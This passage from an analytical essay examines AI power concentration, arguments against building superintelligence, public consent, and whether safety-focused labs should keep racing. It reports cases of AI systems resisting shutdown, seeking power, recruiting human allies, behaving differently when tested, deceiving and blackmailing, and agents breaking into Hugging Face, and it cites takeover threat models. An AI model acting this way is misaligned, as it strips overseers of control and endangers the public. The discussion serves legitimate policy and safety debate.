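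Exclusive access to advanced AI could be decisive even if no AI system is disloyal. If AI takes over AI research, the company that gets there first could pull away from the others, and its leaders would have abilities that nobody outside could match or even detect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that the size of the lead would depend on how the growth rate changes over time. If two companies grow at the same steady exponential rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but if growth itself speeds up, the gap widens even when both follow exactly the same path.

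Suppose that each company's capacity doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, then in six weeks, and that one company started six months before the other. Even if the follower makes no mistakes and stays exactly six months behind, the gap in capacity widens. The leader has 1.4 times its rival's capacity a year after it started, twice as much after 18 months, and nearly five times as much after 22 and a half months.

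Power could also concentrate without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because they work and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, that reason would weaken. In Hadshar's illustration, a fictional company called Apex wins three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing AI. Apex's systems come to draft most of the council's proposals and assess the options, and they quietly favor Apex. When the president tries to block a merger, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake America, and the president gives up. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

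The story is only an illustration, and the argument has several weak points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and rivals all fail to correct it. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as Hadshar acknowledges, and the people who hold power today would fight to keep it. No company has yet turned a lead into anything like dominance, and according to Amodei, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead of a few months might one day be enough, as the example above shows, but only if growth accelerates that sharply.

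The theory also assumes that AI does what its operators want. An executive whose company cannot keep a model inside its test environment, as OpenAI could not in July 2026, would take a serious risk by relying on it to carry out a coup. Hadshar accepts that fear of misaligned AI might deter people who want to seize power. Better alignment would reduce the danger that AI escapes human control, but it would also make AI more useful to anyone who wanted to control everyone else. Safety research could therefore make a seizure of power more likely unless someone also decides whom the AI should refuse to obey.

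### Putting the friction back

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to restore the old need for cooperation. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law even when their operators order them to break it, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal commands. Companies and armies could require several people to approve any consequential action. The LessWrong essay also suggests that AI systems with different allegiances could watch one another, an idea borrowed from James Madison, who wanted ambition to counteract ambition.

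Outside auditors could test models for hidden loyalties, and stronger security inside the company would make it harder for anyone to tamper with training. Governments could require companies to disclose what their models can do, how they use the models internally and which instructions they train the models to follow. Better protection for whistleblowers would help, because anyone plotting inside a company still needs some employees to keep quiet, at least until AI replaces them.

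Hadshar suggests preventing exclusive access to the best systems by sharing them widely whenever that is safe. When it isn't, several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors, should have access, so that no one is far ahead of everyone else. Contracts between governments and AI companies could limit how much influence either side gains. Building data centers in democracies outside the United States would spread the ability to run the systems.

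She doesn't claim that the whole list would be enough. Someone already in charge could remove a safeguard once it became inconvenient, and closer government supervision might stop a chief executive from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so. Audits and rules requiring several approvals look like the best places to start, because neither side could easily use them against the other.

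### Leaders who share the worry

Some of the people with the most power over AI say they are uneasy about it. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", with "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading the companies. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) also reports that he had warned in January about personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence they would buy. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This would deal with part of that problem, but it doesn't settle who decides what Claude may do.

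If Amodei got his position by luck, that strengthens the case against leaving such power with whoever happens to hold it, whereas a president at least has the job because voters chose them.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which "a small handful of companies" use and control superintelligence with one he thought much better, in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He wrote that society should make the key decisions about AI through democratic processes, rather than leaving them to AI labs alone. Two weeks earlier, after the attack on his home, he had blamed much of the industry's drama on "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'". He compared this philosophy to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts most of those who touch it, and wrote that OpenAI wanted to be a stakeholder but "not to have all the power". PC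 Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* asked why an unelected leader should be a stakeholder at all if the goal is to democratize the technology.

On David Senra's podcast in August 2026, Altman repeated the warning about a few powerful companies. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He criticized people so worried about the risks that they conclude, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* took this as a reference to Amodei and reported that Altman also opposes government regulation of AI. If that is a fair summary of his position, it is hard to reconcile with his April essay, because democracies usually make decisions about an industry through regulation.

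OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise rejects power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". The company's main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to capable AI. But a person who uses ChatGPT has no say in when OpenAI trains a stronger model or how much risk it accepts, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the product. Under the company's rules, those decisions belong to Altman, subject to the board. Wide access could make many people richer and more capable without giving them any of that authority. Altman acknowledges in his essay that access is not enough, but his company has not yet handed over the decisions.

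### Spread it or guard it

People who think a few companies hold too much power disagree about what to do. Some want to spread advanced AI so widely that nobody can dominate. Others would accept a small number of developers under strict checks.

Konwinski wants a research commons, in which universities, companies and charities pool enough money and computing power to work openly on the most advanced AI. His model is the early internet. Vint Cerf helped to develop protocols that let any network connect to any other, Tim Berners-Lee designed a web on which anyone could build, and people created new industries without needing permission. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but he thinks openness makes such disasters less likely. He compares AI to medicine and aviation, which became safer because outsiders could find mistakes.

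The internet is an imperfect comparison because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while Konwinski puts the cost of training a frontier model in the billions of dollars. He concedes that his commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons could train independent experts and check the companies' claims, but it would be much less able to stop a company that had pulled far ahead.

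Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues on political grounds for distributing this power. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes in *All Watched Over* (2026), and he includes AI itself among the parties. He objects to a possibility that Amodei once raised, with much uncertainty, in which AI systems give people resources based on what the systems judge deserves reward, because he thinks this resembles a benevolent dictatorship. He argues that America has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or geniuses. He also distrusts emergencies as a reason to limit freedom. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, but he thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case.

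Barak wrote the essay after a discussion with Altman, though he says the views are his own. The history he recounts is a good warning against exaggerated threats. It is a weaker guide to a threat that could kill millions of people the first time it appears, because a country can't undo an epidemic the way it can repeal a bad surveillance law.

The strongest objection to distribution is that it spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is not given in the *OpenAI email archives* warned Musk that publishing AI research freely might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever largely agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. As the company got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make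 sense to start being less open". He added that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered, "Yup".

Two months later Brockman argued for distribution, saying that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This is true only if defense can keep up with attack, which probably varies by field. In cybersecurity, defenders with the same model as the attacker can look for the same flaws and repair them first. But a new virus may spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine. Altman uses this example when he calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Until those exist, the argument for equal access is much weaker in biology than in software.

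A company that offers a model as an online service can watch for misuse and cut people off, but it also keeps control of the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer stop misuse or recall it. Most of the major Chinese AI companies publish such models, according to TechRadar, which counts two from OpenAI and none from Anthropic. Publishing a model spreads power only in part, because even a downloaded model needs chips. According to the LessWrong essay, anyone running AI on a large scale still depends on a few companies, such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the owners of the biggest data centers.

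The argument for having only a few closely watched developers is that a dangerous capability could leak from fewer places, and developers would be under less pressure to skimp on safety in order to win. Hadshar takes these benefits seriously, but she doubts that the choice is between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe, since regulation, international agreements and technical safeguards could reduce the same risks. She also warns that competing to become the only developer left could make everyone more reckless. The founding of OpenAI supports this warning, because its founders feared that Google would build the technology first and created another competitor in response.

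*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe. Hadshar's compromise, in which everyone gets what is safe to share and several independent bodies get the rest, seems better than either extreme. But someone has to decide which capabilities are safe to share, and at the frontier companies that is still mostly the developer, which has commercial reasons to call its own profitable model safe and a rival's open model dangerous.

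## The view that no one should build superintelligence yet

Audits, shared access and rules requiring several approvals can work only if people can control a superintelligence once a company has built it. Some critics think that whoever builds one will soon lose control of it, so to them it hardly matters who does. Others object that the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it, which would be true even if the system could be controlled. Both groups conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

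### Why control might fail

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded FLI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could not control superintelligence. He says "meaningful human control" requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. These abilities depend on one another. For example, an off switch is little use to people who don't understand the system well enough to know when to press it.

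He then argues that control is a contest, because it matters most when people and the system have different goals. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), explains why their goals might differ. Almost any goal a company gives a system, such as making a lot of money or reducing pollution, is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a competent system has reason to gather power and protect itself. Because it would also be faster than its operators and better at strategy, Aguirre expects them to lose control, whatever restrictions they impose at the start.

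Next he supposes that the system is perfectly aligned and acts only to help. He compares its operator to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of his company, so that a week for him is nearly a year for his staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI that the employees would mean well but couldn't wait for their chief executive, so they would find ways to work around him. Clark calls the analogy "quite persuasive", even though his own company is in the race to build superintelligence.

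Complexity widens the gap. Aguirre cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of control theory that he paraphrases as saying a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. A person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors, unable to run the company even if the bylaws required it to do whatever the fern wanted.

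Finally, competition could lead people to hand control to AI systems without the systems having to seize it. A general whose enemy uses AI to make faster decisions will feel pressure to do the same. If the system's advice keeps turning out to be good, the general's job will eventually be only to approve it.

Aguirre thinks superintelligence would take power from people rather than give it to them. A tool makes its user more powerful, but a system that understands more than its user and acts before the user can respond ends up making the decisions itself. Being the first company to build one would only determine "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". If Aguirre is right, Musk's critics at OpenAI underestimated the danger when they feared an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017, because the dictator would soon lose control of the system.

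The appeal to Ashby's law is the weakest part of Aguirre's argument. People control many things far more complicated than themselves, because they care about only a few of the outcomes. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but he admits in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. Operators could also narrow the speed gap by running a system slowly or making it wait for approval, and Aguirre proposes chips with built-in speed limits. Companies would be reluctant to use these chips while their rivals did not, so his argument depends more on competition than the fern analogy suggests. He also accepts that developers might one day build a controllable superintelligence out of formally verified parts, but only if they reversed nearly all of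 their present priorities.

His point about understanding is harder to answer. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that people routinely delegate power to experts such as central bankers, and that this works because a legislature can understand the experts' decisions well enough to judge them and take the power back. Courts, auditors and legislatures can usually make up for one another's failures. With a superintelligence, they might all fail together, because each relies on people being able to judge what the system is doing.

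Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Aguirre in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. As Steven Adler explains in his review, they compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test only in approximate conditions until it reaches another planet. The Mars Polar Lander apparently crashed because its designers had not anticipated everything it would meet. Its designers could build another probe, but nobody could retry after an extinction. Most experts are less certain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%.

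### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped to invent the standard method of training models on human feedback. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

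He put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing them down. A week later, in an interview titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the present pace. These are one expert's estimates, and other experts would give very different numbers. But he has worked on this problem at both a frontier company and in the US government, and he gave reasons for his estimates. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was struck by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

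Christiano also said that a system resisting a shutdown could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Aguirre's contest is easier to picture if the system does not have to fight everyone at once.

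The two men don't agree on everything. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, but he does not call control impossible. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he expects to take months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view.

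Unusually for someone with these opinions, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, and he wrote at the time that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网科技, 2026) adds that he did not mean his appointment as an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He gave the interview as a private citizen.

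*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) objects that Christiano's seat on the board undermines his warning, and asks why he works with the company if he believes it. One answer is that he also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can overrule Altman. Few positions would be more useful to someone who fears a catastrophe. The objection would be much stronger if the committee approved a model that Christiano thought too dangerous and he stayed on.

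### Nobody asked

Émile Torres, a longtime critic of the ideologies behind the race to AGI, complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, 2026) that AI companies never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots, let alone superintelligence. Torres calls this "a form of tyranny".

Torres asks readers to imagine a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company. Yet by Torres's account, Amodei puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25%, and Musk puts it at 20%. The analogy also holds for smaller probabilities, since no regulator would license a fertilizer with even a 1% chance of killing everyone on a continent.

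In 2016, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held the election. Torres calls the promise a lie. Abandoning the plan doesn't prove that, but Altman clearly understood even then why people would object to having no say.

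Torres also predicts that voters would probably end the "entire endeavor" if they could. The evidence for this mostly shows that workers and the public dislike today's AI, and plenty of people who dislike chatbots at work would not vote to ban them. The prediction is better supported for superintelligence, since most people in FLI's 2025 poll agreed that nobody should build it until it is safe.

### What consent could mean

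Each patient can refuse a medical treatment, but that rule cannot work for a risk that everyone shares, because a single refusal would block superintelligence forever. The same rule would forbid a halt, since people with incurable diseases have not agreed to wait for treatments that AI might find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban that might last for decades, and acknowledges that the ban would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities. Whether development continues or stops, some people will have to live with a decision they opposed, so consent has to mean a fair collective decision.

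A referendum would be the most direct kind of public consent. But an American majority can't consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, and nobody has the authority to hold a worldwide vote. The result would also depend heavily on whether the ballot mentioned human extinction or a cure for cancer.

A legislature can hear evidence, attach conditions to its approval and change its mind. Democracies accepted nuclear power in roughly this way. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, according to Rost, though the debate had no legal force. Legislators have a selfish reason to take an interest because, as Aguirre points out, the American and Chinese governments would lose control of their countries if humanity lost control to AI.

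A treaty would cover the most people. Aguirre wants China and the United States each to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and then to agree with other countries on strict limits to the computing power that any AI system may use. He thinks inspectors could verify the limits because only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that the two countries trust each other too little for any weaker arrangement. He thinks tracking the chips is fairly easy, but finding out what they are computing needs more research. Many of the governments that signed such a treaty would be unelected, so their approval would be a poor substitute for their citizens' consent, though they would still represent far more people than the boards of five American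 companies do.

Whichever method people used, they would need to know what they were agreeing to. Kokotajlo expects that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best models, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He wants a democratic process to choose those minds' values, which is a separate question from whether to build them.

Consent also normally includes the right to withdraw it. Voters who regret their choice can vote differently next time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible. If that is correct, people could not change their decision later, and their descendants would have no say in it. Rost notes that even the political theory most tolerant of rule without consent, which treats rulers as trustees, requires that people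 be able to end the arrangement. This is the best reason to ask for consent before anyone builds the system, when a refusal would still have an effect.

### How far the replies go

**Alignment may improve along with the systems.** Companies hope to use each model to help align the next, and Christiano himself hopes that AI will find the solution. Aguirre answers by returning to his fern analogy. The fern charms a first grader into looking after it, the first grader writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Whether the company then serves the fern depends on how much its leaders care about ferns, and hardly at all on the instructions. The analogy is a little unfair, because developers train their models rather than just leaving them instructions. But mistakes could build up from one model to the next, and people could not easily check the most advanced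 ones. Models can already recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior, as Christiano told his audience in Toronto.

Solving alignment would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, but it would not give people control, because a perfectly aligned superintelligence would still look after them according to its own judgment. Aguirre would not accept that, though some people gladly would. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies, and alignment does not remove it. Better alignment does weaken the demand for public consent, since people don't expect to vote on a new painkiller once a regulator has approved it.

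**Many technologies began without consent.** Nobody voted for the car or the internet, and societies made both safer after they had spread. This is a good answer to Torres's complaint about chatbots, but it works less well for superintelligence. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a crashed plane or a melted-down reactor does terrible damage but does not work against the people trying to limit it, as a power-seeking AI would. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that humanity will have chances to intervene, but doubts that cutting off a superintelligence's resources or shutting it down would work once it exists. There are also precedents for restraint. Armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though Aguirre thinks they probably could.

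**If only some developers stop, the others will get ahead.** This is a strong objection to one company or country stopping alone, and it is why Aguirre wants a treaty. He adds that nobody can win a "suicide race". Late in the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders came to see that nuclear winter would ruin the attacker even if the other side never struck back, and they agreed to reduce their arsenals. But both sides had to believe that attacking would ruin them. If the Chinese government or a rival company thinks it can control a superintelligence, it will keep going even if Aguirre is right, and a country that stopped alone would gain some time at most.

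Christiano argues that the fear of rivals is a reason to stop some work now, because rivals can't steal methods that haven't been invented. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If the companies race ahead and slow down only when their models become frightening, a rival could steal the methods and carry on without them.

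## The view that careful developers should lead

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis accept that AI could cause human extinction, but all three continue to build it. They expect that if they stopped, somebody else would build it, perhaps with less care. Anthropic makes this argument and describes its work as "a calculated bet on our part", in words quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic reasons, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers less concerned about safety.

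### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Amodei was once OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop its early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2019 and 2020, he and several colleagues measured how models improved as they grew. The first models they measured cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that the trend would continue up to models costing $10 billion.

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei describes what happened next. OpenAI's leaders mostly accepted the forecast, but Amodei's group thought that such an important technology had to be built in "absolutely the right way". It thought that models were hard to predict and control, and that governments would want to use them. The group "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", so they left at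 the end of 2020. Amodei didn't give detailed reasons in the interview, but the private notes that The New Yorker later obtained were blunter and blamed Altman.

Amodei calls the years since then "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. It is a poor experiment because Anthropic and OpenAI compete and each changes what the other does, as his best example shows. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held back its release for about six months, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's founders meant what they said, since they may have given up one of the most valuable opportunities in the history of software. It is also evidence that one company's restraint does very little to delay a race.

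### What a place at the front is for

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that powerful AI is coming anyway. He wrote that the recipe for building it is simple, and consists mostly of the right data and a great deal of computing power. If one company didn't build it, he argued, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

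He did see a way to gain a few years. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. This is in some tension with his view that nobody could enforce a halt. If governments can track chips well enough to hold China back, they might also be able to track them under a treaty of the kind Aguirre wants. Export controls would be easier, though, because they need only a few friendly countries to cooperate, while a treaty needs China's cooperation.

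Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company thought cautious people could not just study the dangers of powerful AI from a university while others built it. Some of the worst problems may arise only in systems close to human ability, so researchers may not be able to find them in small models. Some safety methods also need a large model. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need to work with a large model to prove that too.

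Amodei adds that working with these systems corrects bad theories. In his January essay, he wrote that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often a neat argument turns out to be wrong. Many predictions of disaster assume a model will relentlessly pursue a single goal, but Anthropic's researchers found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. This is a fair reply to anyone who considers catastrophe certain. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, which nobody can study yet because it doesn't exist. Amodei himself also says developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat.

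Anthropic admitted in 2023 that research done for the sake of safety could speed up the spread of a dangerous technology. It also admitted that the alignment problem might be unsolvable, in which case its job would be to warn others and perhaps to help halt AI progress. Since the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot", it said it should always act as if the problem could be unsolvable. That is an admirable rule, but the people best placed to notice the signs would have the strongest reasons to explain them away, and a company with shareholders would find it very hard to announce that its main product should not exist.

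A company at the front can also influence its rivals. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. His favorite example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security as models become more dangerous. Other leading companies followed Anthropic's example and published similar policies within months, but such a policy lowers the risk only if a company keeps to it when that is expensive.

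Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in this plan. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Altman's case depends less on being more careful than everyone else. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, he and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of what it can do for science, medicine and national security. They also argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei worries that commercial competition pushes companies to take more risks. Both can be right, because they describe different dangers. If several companies were evenly matched, each would find it harder to dominate the world, but also harder to stop and check its work.

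Hassabis's reasons are the least documented. VandeHei portrays him as a reluctant competitor who doubted the scaling methods that put Altman and Amodei ahead. If this portrayal is right, he is in the race because it already exists, which is the simplest version of the argument.

VandeHei also reports that Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The story of Amodei's hero, Szilard, gives mixed support to the case for building a dangerous thing before worse people do. Szilard had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had learned that it was nowhere near one. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Szilard no longer had any say in it, and his petition to the president in July 1945 failed.

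### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows when joining the race would make the world safer. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads the race and 20% if a careless one does. Suppose also that a careful newcomer would raise the chance that a careful company leads from 30% to 60%. The total risk would then fall from 17% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%) to 14% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%).

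But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the extra competition raises both companies' risks by more than three points, joining does harm. Joining could also do more good than the basic calculation shows, if the careless company copies the newcomer's safeguards.

| Situation | Risk if a careful company leads | Risk if a careless company leads | Chance that a careful company leads | Total risk |
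|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 10% | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| The newcomer joins, with no side effects | 10% | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| It joins, and competition adds five points to both risks | 15% | 25% | 60% | 19% |
| It joins, and the careless company copies its safeguards | 10% | 15% | 60% | 12% |

The benefit of joining is the rise in the careful company's chance of leading, multiplied by the difference between the two risks. Here that is 0.3 times 10 points, or 3 points. If the careful company's risk is 18% instead of 10%, the benefit shrinks to 0.6 points, and a small amount of added haste would cancel it. The case for joining therefore depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is. Amodei would presumably estimate a large difference, and Mowshowitz, who thinks poorly of even Anthropic's standards, a much smaller one.

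Leaving an existing company can also make it more dangerous, if the people who leave were the ones restraining it. In the example, joining stops being worthwhile once the careless company's risk rises from 20% to 27.5%. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have been more careful if Amodei's group had stayed, although his account of its leaders suggests that the group had limited influence.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the technology. If the newcomer's founders stayed out of the race and campaigned for a worldwide halt, they would have to raise the chance of a halt by about 18 percentage points to reduce the total risk as much as joining would. Amodei can ignore this option because he thinks a halt is infeasible, and 18 points is a lot to expect from one group of campaigners. But people who think a treaty is possible have a good reason to reject his conclusion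 even if they trust him completely.

The founders who make this calculation choose the numbers themselves. The people most likely to join are those who most overestimate their own caution or underestimate everyone else's. Outsiders should therefore discount a founder's estimate somewhat, even if the founder is honest.

### Warning of a race while running it

In a September 2026 Fortune article, Umoh criticized AI's leaders for trying to win a race they fear. Umoh compares their position to the choice the economist Albert Hirschman described between "exit", leaving an institution that is going wrong, and "voice", trying to change it from inside. Employees such as Coxon can leave, but chief executives have to decide whether to slow down, and Umoh argues that at some point a warning has to change what a company does.

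Executives can warn about a race to build superintelligence while taking part in it without being hypocrites, just as a government can call for disarmament and keep its weapons until others agree to give up theirs. The charge of hypocrisy is fairer when executives describe a danger but then make no sacrifices.

In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of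 dollars in damage.

His plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. The second is legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own.

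Amodei still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense. He writes that models were then too weak to show the dangers that mattered, so studying them would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. This objection applies only to using the pause for alignment research. FLI's letter also called for regulators, auditors and shared safety rules, and officials could have begun work on those without a model to study.

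In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but still doesn't want him to decide how fast AI should develop. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also complains that Amodei mostly wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs, which would give Anthropic an advantage. The second complaint is weaker. Any company that was safer than its rivals would gain from a law requiring safety, so the advantage alone does not make the law a bad idea.

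On September 23, Amodei and Altman took their warnings to the United Nations Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei warned of "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed AI badly. He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, find ways to verify what models can do, and set common testing standards. Both men wanted to prevent one company or country from holding all the power.

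Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took them at their word. He said they were telling the world in stark terms that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that such worries were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or to constrain it with new global bodies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted countries to promote open-source models and warned against powers that seek "digital hegemony".

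The appeals fit the theory that careful developers can inform governments, and they persuaded at least one foreign secretary. But the speakers gave up little by making them, because the American government, which has the most power over both companies, had no intention of granting the request and can veto any Security Council resolution. Amodei had complained in June that politics moves too slowly for AI. A leader who believes that has more reason to consider what his own company should do before governments act.

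### Whether to hand over decisions

Being careful with a superintelligence could mean keeping it under human control, or making sure it is good enough to be trusted with control. In November 2026, the leaders of the frontier companies argued publicly about whether people should ever let a superintelligence decide for them.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had come to accept a future in which AI increasingly runs governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

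In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting a man who was building AI at a big laboratory and expected a benevolent "AI God" to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying, which he feared most. His answer shows a gap in the case for careful developers. The arithmetic above counts only catastrophes, so a future in which machines kindly look after people forever would count as a complete success. Many people who distrust AI's leaders would consider that future a catastrophe too.

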